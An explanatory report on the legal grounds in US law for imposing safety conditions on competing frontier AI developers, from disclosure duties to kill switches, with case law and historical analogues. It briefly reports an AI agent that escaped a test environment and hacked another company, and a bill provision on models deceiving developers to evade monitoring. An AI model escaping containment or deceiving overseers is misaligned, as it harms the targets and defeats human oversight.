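# Legal bases for imposing safety conditions on competing frontier AI developers

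## What a safety condition is and what makes one lawful

A safety condition is a legal requirement that a government imposes to reduce harm to other people, and that an AI developer must meet to train, use, release or sell a model. Most such conditions fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these companies by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), often together with revenue. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring counts only a handful of models above it so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

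Congress has passed no general safety statute for frontier AI, so American developers are subject to state laws and to federal statutes written for other purposes. Members of Congress have offered many bills, one of which appeared days after an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The requirements in the bills and state laws range from publishing a document on a website to stopping all advanced development.

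### The ladder of conditions

Safety conditions can be ranked roughly by how much of the decision to release a model they leave to the company. The lightest is a duty to publish a safety plan. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require a large developer to post a plan on its website and follow it. The plan would give the thresholds at which the company treats a model as dangerous, how it checks models against them, how it decides whether to deploy, and how it protects the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The danger in question is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plan, but the company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether to deploy.

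Another condition requires developers to tell an agency when something goes wrong. California's SB 53 gives them fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). An incident can fall well short of a disaster. The FRONTIER Act's list includes the theft of a model's weights. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The bill's penalty would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

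A mandatory test involves the government before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying such a model without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would test the model and give the developer a report, but the bill sets no pass mark, so the developer could then release the model whatever the report contained.

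An audit examines the company as well as its models. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent auditor annually, and violations of the law cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor measures the company against its own published framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Show Your Work* (2026), so the audit is only as demanding as that document. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which are not law, would address this by having the state write the baseline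 standards. It is arguable whether an annual audit is a heavier burden than a test before release, because the audit covers more of the company but doesn't delay any model.

Approval before release is a bigger step because the government decides whether a model may be released. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a licensing and certification system in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may market its product. The proposal draws on three federal agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials to a final review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. For AI, Mark and Scher would require approval for training, for releasing weights, and for providing access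 through an API, the interface by which customers' software calls a model. Congress has considered related proposals. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023 to early 2025) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI firms.

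A government can also leave a model on the market but restrict who may use it. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models.

The heaviest condition is an order to halt, which can cover a single model or a whole line of work. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, described in Roll Call, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusal. A company that had not built the required "kill switch" would face up to $2 million a day. A broader proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow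 it down''* (2026). The proposal also includes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Governor of California has floated a power of intermediate scope, to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

### Rivals without a franchise

Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a small number of firms build frontier AI. These firms are still rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell similar services to the same customers, who can switch between them.

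That sets them apart from a water company or an electric utility, which is usually a natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, usually because a second set of pipes or wires would be wasteful. American states gave such a utility a franchise, an exclusive right to serve a territory, and in return the utility accepted public control of its prices and a duty to serve everyone. No state has granted a frontier developer a territory or protected it from losing customers to competitors. The usual reason for regulating a utility is therefore missing, and a government that wants to impose conditions on these companies needs another one.

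Where legislators set the threshold also affects competition, since a duty may bind one firm but not its rival. Ball objects to thresholds based on the model because the frontier moves, so a number that covers only the leaders today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the company as a whole instead. The projected jump from a handful of models to more than 200 supports his point that a fixed number will cover more over time. The FRONTIER Act meets part of his objection by adding revenue and AI spending to the definition. Its duty to publish a plan would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need assessments from government-licensed verification bodies. A Commerce Department official could raise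 all of these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

### The layers of American law

The Constitution is the top layer of law. It lists what Congress may do and protects people and companies against the government. Statutes, which Congress passes and the president signs, come next. Agency rules rank below statutes and fill in details that a statute has told the agency to supply. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies under him. Each layer depends on those above it, so a court will set aside a rule that goes beyond its statute and refuse to enforce a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. The states have the same arrangement, with their own constitutions, legislatures, agencies and governors.

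The FRONTIER Act would impose the duty to publish a plan by statute and leave the plan's minimum contents to regulation. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would have 180 days to issue the regulations. The bill requires them to follow section 553 of title 5 of the United States Code, the general procedure under which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final text.

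A president or governor cannot create a duty for a private company by executive order alone; the order has to draw on a power that a constitution or statute already gives. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to draft AI safety rules, including a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later, the state released its recommendations on baseline standards and shutdown orders. They do not bind developers until the legislature enacts them or an agency finds authority for them in an existing statute.

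### Three questions for every condition

A safety condition is lawful only if the level of government imposing it has the power to do so. States have the police power, a general authority to regulate for health, safety and welfare, so they need no special grant of power to pass a safety law. Congress has no such general authority and can act only under a power listed in the Constitution. For safety law, this is usually the commerce power, its authority over trade among the states and with foreign nations. Federal drafters therefore tie safety laws to commerce. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and counts its research spending only if the money is "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce".

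Where the federal and state governments both hold the power, a valid federal law can displace state law on the same subject (preemption). The Senate draft would override state AI laws, Stan reported, but the SAFE AI Act, an outline from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would let states adopt stronger protections, as the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

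**Has a law given the power to the body using it?** Even if Congress could require a test, the Secretary of Energy can require one only if a statute grants that power. This grant is called a delegation. Bills differ in how much they delegate. The Lieu–Moran bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency determine which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would delegate less. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Vague delegations are risky because, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system for AI will need new legislation.

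**Does a right or a procedural rule block it?** A developer may claim a right to free speech, to property in its trade secrets, to a fair hearing before a penalty, or to equal treatment with its rivals. It may also argue that the agency skipped a step in making the rule. Few rights are absolute, so when a company says that a law infringes one, the court often has to choose among three main levels of scrutiny.

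Rational basis review is the most lenient standard, and courts apply it to ordinary economic and safety regulation. A law stands if it could reasonably be thought to serve a legitimate public purpose. The challenger carries the burden, and the government need not produce evidence.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the burden shifts to the government, which must show that it has a substantial interest and that the rule fits that interest reasonably closely. Courts apply this test to many limits on advertising and to rules that target conduct but incidentally restrict some speech.

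Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive this test.

The choice of test often settles the case, and that choice depends on whether the court sees a model as a product or as expression. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment is likely to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

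### A duty to test, taken through all three

Congress almost certainly has the power to enact the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, since the bill covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and developers sell their models across state lines. The bill also clearly delegates authority, since it names the Secretary of Energy, sets the compute threshold and fixes the minimum fine. If the secretary demanded the tests the bill requires without such a statute, the demand would probably fail for lack of delegated authority.

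The last question is harder. A developer could call the ban on deployment a prior restraint, a rule that forbids expression before it happens unless the government permits it. It could also object to handing over its weights and training data, and to a fine of $1 million a day under a bill that provides for no hearing. The government would reply that it is regulating a product, and that any developer who takes part may release anything. Under rational basis review, that reply should be enough. Under strict scrutiny, the lack of a pass mark would help the government because it lightens the burden on the developer. But it would also make the test hard to defend as narrowly tailored to preventing harm, since a model could go on sale however badly it did.

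## Why a competitive business can be regulated in the public interest

For nearly sixty years, American judges disagreed about whether a government could set the terms on which ordinary competitive businesses operated, or only those of a special class such as railroads and utilities. In the 1930s, the Supreme Court ruled that a government could set terms for ordinary businesses too. Frontier developers compete with one another and hold no franchise, so a government defending a safety condition would start with the Court's rulings from that decade.

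Most of the relevant cases concern the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. Business owners argued that "liberty" included freedom of contract, the right to buy, sell and hire on whatever terms they could get.

### Grain, bread, meat and ice

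The Supreme Court case *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) arose from the Chicago grain trade. Midwestern farmers sent their crops to the city's elevators, huge warehouses that held grain until ships or trains could take it east. Nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators, agreed on storage rates each year and published them in January. An Illinois law of 1871 required elevator operators to have a license and capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. The firm Munn & Scott had no license and charged more than the cap, and a court fined it $100.

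The Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed the idea that private property can be "affected with a public interest" from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. Waite thought this happened when owners used their property in a way that affected the whole community. Governments had long set the charges of ferries, bakers and innkeepers, and the elevators had something close to a monopoly. Waite conceded that the business was new and fast-growing and that the statute had no exact precedent, but he held that this didn't count against the statute. He also wrote that if any facts could justify the law, judges had to presume that those facts existed.

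Justice Stephen Field argued in dissent that the public had no more interest in grain warehouses than in the houses where families live, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois*. He had a point, since almost any large business affects the community, and litigants spent the next fifty years arguing over what the phrase "public interest" covered.

In the best-known decision upholding freedom of contract, five Supreme Court justices in 1905 struck down a New York law that limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. In the majority opinion, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Lochner v. New York*, Justice Rufus Peckham found no reasonable ground for the limit because he did not think baking was dangerous enough to make it a health measure. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the majority had relied on an economic theory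 that much of the country did not accept.

Kansas lost a similar case over wages. In 1920 it declared the food, clothing and fuel industries to be affected with a public interest and created an Industrial Court to settle wage disputes that threatened supply. That court ordered a small meatpacker, which had lost $100,000 the year before, to raise its wage bill by more than $400 a week. The Supreme Court rejected the order in *Chas. Wolff Packing Company v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923). Chief Justice William Howard Taft recognized only three classes of business with a public interest: businesses with a public grant, such as railroads; a few old callings, such as inns and grist mills; and businesses the public had come to depend on so heavily that it needed protection from exorbitant charges. A legislature could not add a business to the list just by declaring that it belonged there.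 Even if meatpacking did belong, Taft wrote, the state could not force an owner to keep operating on the state's terms.

A 1925 Oklahoma law barred anyone from making or selling ice without a license, and a state commission could refuse a license if existing firms already met local needs. New State Ice, a licensed company, sued to stop a newcomer named Liebmann from building a plant in Oklahoma City, but lost in the Supreme Court in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, compared ice-making to baking or shoemaking, noted that anyone with gas or electricity could now make ice in the kitchen, and said the law tended to create a monopoly at consumers' expense. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, thought a state could reasonably fear that duplicate plants with heavy fixed costs would raise prices and worsen service.

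None of these decisions struck down a safety rule. The New York statute also regulated bakery drainage, plumbing and floors, and Peckham said those parts might well be valid. Taft accepted health inspection of food plants and wrote that "all business is subject to some kinds of public regulation". Sutherland said no one could doubt a state's power to make health rules for ice makers. So even when judges were most hostile to regulation, a state could probably have required a developer to test a model for hazards, though it could not have fixed the developer's prices or turned away a new developer because the market already had enough.

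### Milk, and the argument about utilities

By 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for less than it cost to produce. After a legislative committee heard 254 witnesses and issued a 473-page report, the legislature created a Milk Control Board with power to set prices. The board set the store price at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, and a court convicted him of violating the board's order.

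Nebbia argued that a state could control prices only in a public utility or a monopoly. A developer that claimed today that only utilities and common carriers (businesses, such as railroads, that must serve anyone who pays) can face close regulation would be repeating his argument. In the Supreme Court's *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), Justice Owen Roberts agreed that the milk trade was neither a utility nor a monopoly and held no franchise, but he upheld Nebbia's conviction. He pointed out that Munn & Scott had held no franchise either, and that the Court had upheld price limits for grain elevators in North Dakota, where about 600 elevators along one railroad competed keenly. States also capped the interest on private loans and some lawyers' fees. Roberts concluded that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and that "affected with a public interest"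 meant only that the government had an adequate reason to regulate.

After this, a law satisfied due process if it was not arbitrary and if its means had a "real and substantial relation" to a proper aim. The legislature was to decide whether free competition served the public. Four justices dissented, but according to Tushnet's *The Hughes Court* (2022), later commentators treat Roberts's opinion as a foundation for the decisions after 1937 that allowed extensive economic regulation.

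Utility status still has some legal effect. The Supreme Court said in the meatpacking case that a railroad that accepts a franchise takes on a duty to keep running, while other owners may close when they like. That suggests a state would struggle to make a developer keep a model on sale. The Fourth Amendment also allows officials to inspect some premises in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. A developer could therefore demand a chance to object before inspectors searched its offices, but it would still have to obey the safety rule.

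### From a 473-page report to a plausible guess

New York had a long factual record behind its milk law. Over the next two decades the Court stopped requiring one.

In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), hotel employee Elsie Parrish sued for the minimum wage that Washington State guaranteed to women. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes ruled for her and observed that the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract (National Constitution Center, *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*). He wrote that liberty protects people from arbitrary restraint but does not give them "immunity from reasonable regulations" (quoted in Open Casebook).

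In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on the interstate shipment of "filled" milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of cream. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that ordinary commercial regulation stands unless the facts rule out any rational basis for it. In a footnote, he left room for stricter review of laws that restrict rights named in the Constitution, such as free speech. A developer challenging a safety condition therefore has good reason to plead free speech instead of freedom of contract.

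Under *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), a legislature has to prove little to justify regulating a business. Oklahoma had barred opticians from fitting lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye doctor. Justice William O. Douglas upheld the law based on reasons the legislature might have had, without examining the law's actual history (Mahoney, *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co*, 1986). It was enough that there was "an evil at hand for correction" and that someone might think the law was a rational way to correct it (quoted in Open Casebook).

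Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test to due process challenges against AI rules. They think a developer has an interest in innovating but no fundamental right to do so. They are probably right about conditions that don't affect speech. A legislature would still be wise to build a record, as New York did, because it can't be sure a court will choose the lenient test.

### How far Congress's commerce power extends

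A state can rely on its police power, but Congress must also show that it is regulating commerce, which has rarely been difficult since the New Deal. Sikkenga, in *Lochner v. New York*, notes that the Court upheld federal rules on wages and hours under the commerce power in *United States v. Darby* (1941).

*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) extended Congress's commerce power to goods produced for the producer's own use. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal quota of 11.1 acres of wheat but planted 23, and he used much of the crop on his own farm. The Court upheld his penalty because many farmers growing their own wheat instead of buying it would together affect the national market, even if one farmer's wheat did not.

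*United States v. Lopez* (1995) set the first modern limit on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things moving in it, and activities that substantially affect it. Five justices held that Congress could not use this power to make carrying a gun near a school a federal crime, because carrying the gun was not an economic activity and the statute did not require any link to commerce in the particular case. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), however, the Court let Congress ban home-grown medical marijuana that California allowed, because Congress could rationally think that exempting it would undermine federal control of the national market.

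*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) set another limit on the commerce power. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices said that Congress can use the commerce power to regulate what people do in a market but not to make them enter one. The requirement survived because Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues upheld the penalty as a tax.

When customers in every state pay to use a model over the internet, Congress can regulate those sales directly, as it regulated interstate shipments of filled milk. It doesn't need to add up indirect effects on interstate commerce.

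Congress can probably also regulate a model that its developer uses only internally. A company that uses its own model to write software is in roughly Filburn's position, since it makes for itself what it would otherwise buy, though on a far larger scale. *Raich* also supports this, because Congress could rationally think that a rule for released models would fail if companies could run more dangerous ones in private. The agent that escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is good evidence for that view. *Lopez* would help a developer only if a court saw the work as non-economic, which is more plausible for a university laboratory than for a company with billions in revenue. A statute's wording could be a bigger obstacle. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers only systems for use in commerce, so a developer could argue that the bill excludes purely internal models, even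 if Congress had the power to include them.

Most safety conditions avoid the *NFIB* problem of ordering a firm to do something it has not chosen to do, because they apply to something the developer is already doing. For example, they might require a company that trains a model to test it or to build in a way to shut it down. Ordering a cloud company that has never trained a frontier model to build one for the country's defense would be much more doubtful under the commerce power. Ordering an existing developer to create a defensive tool it had no plans for falls between the two. The government would argue that the developer, unlike the uninsured people in *NFIB*, is already in the market, and the developer would argue that it has never sold that product. Congress could also use its taxing, spending or defense powers.

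### Four reasons a legislature can give

The oldest ground for regulation is harm to people outside the transaction. Waite traced the police power to a maxim that owners must use their property so as not to injure others, and Roberts wrote that nobody has a constitutional right to run a business in a way that injures the public. Someone killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have bought anything from the developer, so neither the price nor the contract would reflect the risk to that person. Causation is difficult to show because attackers have other sources of help, and a legislature that wants to justify a heavy condition should be able to say what the model adds.

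Buyers may also be unable to judge the risk. Shoppers can't see bacteria in milk, and New York had regulated the milk trade for health reasons since 1862, long before it controlled prices. A company buying an AI service can try it out, but it can't see the training data or easily discover how the model behaves in rare situations. This is a better reason to require disclosure and testing than to impose a ban, since a large customer with reliable information can make its own decision.

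National security is mainly a ground for federal regulation. Mark and Scher argue that the government should keep dangerous models away from rogue actors and important intellectual property away from rival countries, and that approval rules would strengthen American competitiveness. The last claim is debatable, because a long approval process could also cause American companies to lose their lead. Judges usually defer to Congress and the president on such questions, and would probably do so here.

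The last ground for regulation is competition itself. If testing takes time and customers go to whoever releases first, a careful company loses business to a careless one. The Supreme Court recounted a similar argument about milk from a committee of New York legislators. Small distributors took no responsibility for surplus milk, which larger ones had to handle. The small distributors could also buy at a blended price that let them undersell the larger ones, who often had to cut their prices in response. The committee warned that farmers with too little income might relax their vigilance against contamination. Hughes likewise accepted that a legislature could act against a "most injurious competition" in which employers gained from paying less than a living wage.

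### A race between two firms

As a hypothetical example, suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth $10 billion. If they release at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If one tests and the other rushes, the one that rushes earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Testing costs $1 billion. An untested release causes an expected $7 billion in harm. The developer bears $2 billion of that in lawsuits and lost reputation, and outsiders bear the other $5 billion.

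| Choices | A's profit | B's profit | Loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | $4 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
| A tests, B rushes | $1 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| A rushes, B tests | $6 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Both rush | $3 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to test a model before release or rush it out. A earns more by rushing whether B tests ($6 billion against $4 billion) or rushes ($3 billion against $1 billion). B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $4 billion if both had tested. Any penalty above $2 billion for an untested release would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. The minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, $1 million a day, would take about five and a half years to reach that amount, so the bill would have to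 rely on its ban on deployment.

The result depends on a large reward for being first. Rushing pays only if the first firm takes more than $6 billion of the $10 billion. If customers were willing to wait for a tested model, the firms would have no reason to race. The result also depends on weak liability. If courts made developers pay for more than $4 billion of the $7 billion in expected harm, both would test without any new statute. The example also assumes that testing removes the danger and that the two firms can't make a binding agreement themselves, which antitrust law might forbid. It leaves out a third developer, perhaps a foreign one, that the rule does not cover and that could take the lead while A and B test.

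It is uncertain how well the example describes the real industry. Mark and Scher suggest that carelessness may be a problem with particular developers rather than the whole industry. They cite 2025 press reports that xAI had not produced a promised safety report and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests, and neither case shows that competition was the cause. But under rational basis review, a legislature would not have to settle that question before acting.

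### Protecting incumbents and drawing thresholds

A law presented as protecting the public can really protect established companies. Large ice firms had asked for the Oklahoma licensing law, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*. The Institute for Justice's *Lochner v. New York* similarly attributes the bakery law to efforts by large factory bakeries and their unionized workers to limit competition from recent immigrants. The institute is a libertarian law firm that litigates against licensing rules, so it has an interest in that reading. Lewis's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (2022) notes that the Court never formally overturned the ice decision, but that the decision's influence faded as judges came to defer to legislatures.

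Federal appeals courts now disagree about whether protecting a favored industry is by itself a legitimate purpose for a law. The leading cases concern state rules that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit struck down Tennessee's rule because it did nothing for safety or consumers and only shielded funeral directors from competition. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit struck down Louisiana's rule in a case brought by monks who made plain wooden caskets. Louisiana did not require a casket for burial or regulate how caskets were built, so the judges could not see what health purpose the sales rule served. But the Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's version in *Powers v. Harris* (2004), saying that a state may favor a local industry if no other law forbids it. The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict.

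Most AI safety conditions would survive even under *Craigmiles*, because testing a model or securing its weights has an obvious connection to safety. Size thresholds also help, since they put the burden on the largest developers and exempt newcomers, unlike Oklahoma's ice law, which burdened newcomers. A licensing law would be vulnerable if it let officials refuse a new developer because existing ones already met demand, or if it required credentials unrelated to risk. State constitutions can be stricter. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court struck down, under the state constitution, a requirement that eyebrow threaders complete 750 hours of training, much of it irrelevant to their work.

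A developer just above a threshold could still object that the number is arbitrary. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations is hardly safer than one trained with slightly more, and revenue measures danger even less directly. *Lee Optical* answers most of this objection. Oklahoma had exempted sellers of ready-made glasses from its rules, and the Court allowed this because states can address a problem one step at a time, as FindLaw explains. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), which Mark and Scher cite, the Court said that such a classification stands if any reasonably conceivable facts support it. Here, compute is a plausible proxy for capability, and revenue is a plausible proxy for the ability to pay for compliance.

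A threshold can also become outdated. Stone wrote in *Carolene Products* that when a law depends on a particular state of facts, a challenger may show that those facts no longer exist. If better training methods produced equally dangerous models with a hundredth of the compute, a developer above the threshold could argue that it no longer tracked risk. The developer would probably lose as long as some models above the threshold were still dangerous, because a legislature may address part of a problem and leave the rest for later.

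## How earlier competitive industries were made subject to safety rules

Congress first imposed safety conditions on competing businesses in 1838, when it regulated steamboat operators. This was almost a century before *Nebbia* confirmed that a government needs only an adequate reason to regulate an ordinary trade. Congress later imposed safety conditions on vaccine makers, meatpackers, drug companies, the aviation industry, carmakers and nuclear reactor builders. It relied on its commerce power every time, and also on its defense powers for reactors.

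| Industry and statutes | Pressure for a law | Condition | Who decided compliance | Court test | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 and 1852 | Boiler explosions, including one that killed 151 people | 1838: inspection without criteria. 1852: yearly pressure test | Inspectors living on owners' fees, then a federal inspection service | *The Daniel Ball* (1870): the Acts covered a boat that never left Michigan but carried interstate goods | No effect from 1838; about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile after 1852 |
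| Vaccines and drugs, 1902, 1938 and 1962 | Contaminated antitoxin, a poisonous elixir, thalidomide | 1902: annual license. 1938: proof of safety before sale. 1962: proof of effectiveness too | Public Health Service, then the FDA | *Abigail Alliance* (2007): no fundamental right to unapproved drugs | Disputed, because both delay and prevented harm are hard to count |
| Meatpacking, 1906 | *The Jungle* and a federal report on Chicago plants | Inspection of animals before slaughter and carcasses after it | Agriculture Department inspectors in the plant | *Pittsburgh Melting Co. v. Totten* (1918): Congress may keep uninspected meat products out of interstate trade | No reliable count of illness before the Act |
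| Aviation, 1938 and 1958 | Crashes, and fear of ruinous competition | Certificates for aircraft designs, factories, pilots and airlines | Federal officials, helped by manufacturers' engineers | *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984): no government liability for defects that its spot checks miss | Safety kept improving after price control ended |
| Cars, 1966 | About 50,000 road deaths a year and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* | Federal performance standards and notice of defects | The manufacturer, with federal checks afterwards | *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972): tests must be objective | Deaths per mile fell 8% in the decade before 1967 and 39% in the decade after |
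| Nuclear power, 1954 | A wish to let private firms build reactors | One permit to build and a license to operate | Atomic Energy Commission, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961): the full safety finding can wait for the operating license | No known public deaths from radiation, but no new reactor orders for decades after 1978 |

### A steamboat law that failed and one that worked

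In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court broke a private monopoly over steamboats in New York waters. Shipyards then built many more boats, and more of them blew up, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. The ruling also gave Congress the authority to act, but Congress passed no safety rules until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838.

The 1838 Act required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid per visit. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a thorough look at a boiler was close to useless without a pressure test.

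In 1852 the U.S. Congress added a pass-or-fail test for steamboat boilers. Inspectors had to pump water into each high-pressure boiler at one and a half times its permitted working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. A passenger boat that did not comply could not get a license, and inspectors who refused a certificate had to give their reasons in writing. The president appointed nine supervisors to oversee the local inspectors, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

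Langlois and colleagues compared steamboat explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 with the distance passengers and crew traveled. They found no effect from the 1838 Act. Their regression for the 1852 Act implies about 65 percent fewer explosions and 83 percent fewer deaths per person-mile, after controlling for crowding, the age of the fleet and the existing trend.

The explosion rate was already falling before the Act. Boilermakers had switched to stronger wrought-iron boiler heads, and a new pump kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat sat at the dock, where most explosions happened. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what Langlois and colleagues project it would have been without the Act. By 1860 it was 58 percent of the projected rate, so the Act may partly have sped up improvements that were coming anyway.

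People at the time gave the law more credit. A supporter's letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* compared more than 500 deaths on the Mississippi and its tributaries in seven months of 1852 with no passenger deaths in the same months of 1853. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply roughly 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852 and ten in 1853. Those rates cover only boiler explosions, which may explain part of the difference between the two sources. Deaths still fell sharply, though 1852 had been a worse year than most.

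Langlois and colleagues suggest that research may have saved more lives than the rules did. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion lasted at least until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long extracts from it.

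The Illinois audit law shares two weaknesses with the 1838 Act: the developer pays the auditor and in effect sets the standard. The law's independence requirement and fines may still make its audits more reliable. Under the 1852 Act, the Treasury introduced a patented "safety guard" for boilers. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the guard as a failure that working engineers resisted. A statute that prescribed one design of AI kill switch would risk the same outcome.

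### Vaccines, drugs and meat

In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin. The antitoxin came from the blood of a horse infected with tetanus, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). That fall eleven people in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. Parents stopped trusting safe products as well. Diphtheria deaths in Chicago rose by a third that November because families refused antitoxin.

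Large manufacturers of vaccines and antitoxins wanted federal licensing. Some city health departments already made their own antitoxin, and the companies feared that more would start and take their business. Congress passed the Biologics Control Act of 1902 without hearings or a floor debate. The Act barred establishments from selling vaccines and antitoxins across state lines without an annual license from the Public Health Service. The drug company Parke-Davis told the service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us." Inspectors recommended refusing licenses to four of the first ten plants they visited, and several companies closed instead of submitting to inspection. The strict rules restored public confidence and removed weaker rivals, but it is unclear which of these the large manufacturers wanted more.

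Anthropic, which asked Congress in June 2026 to make testing of frontier models mandatory, faces a similar suspicion. An analysis from Fudan University argues that the company's proposals cannot be separated entirely from its commercial interests, since safety credentials help it with investors and strengthen its market position. That is a good reason to check whom a rule would exclude, but the danger may still be real, as it was in 1902.

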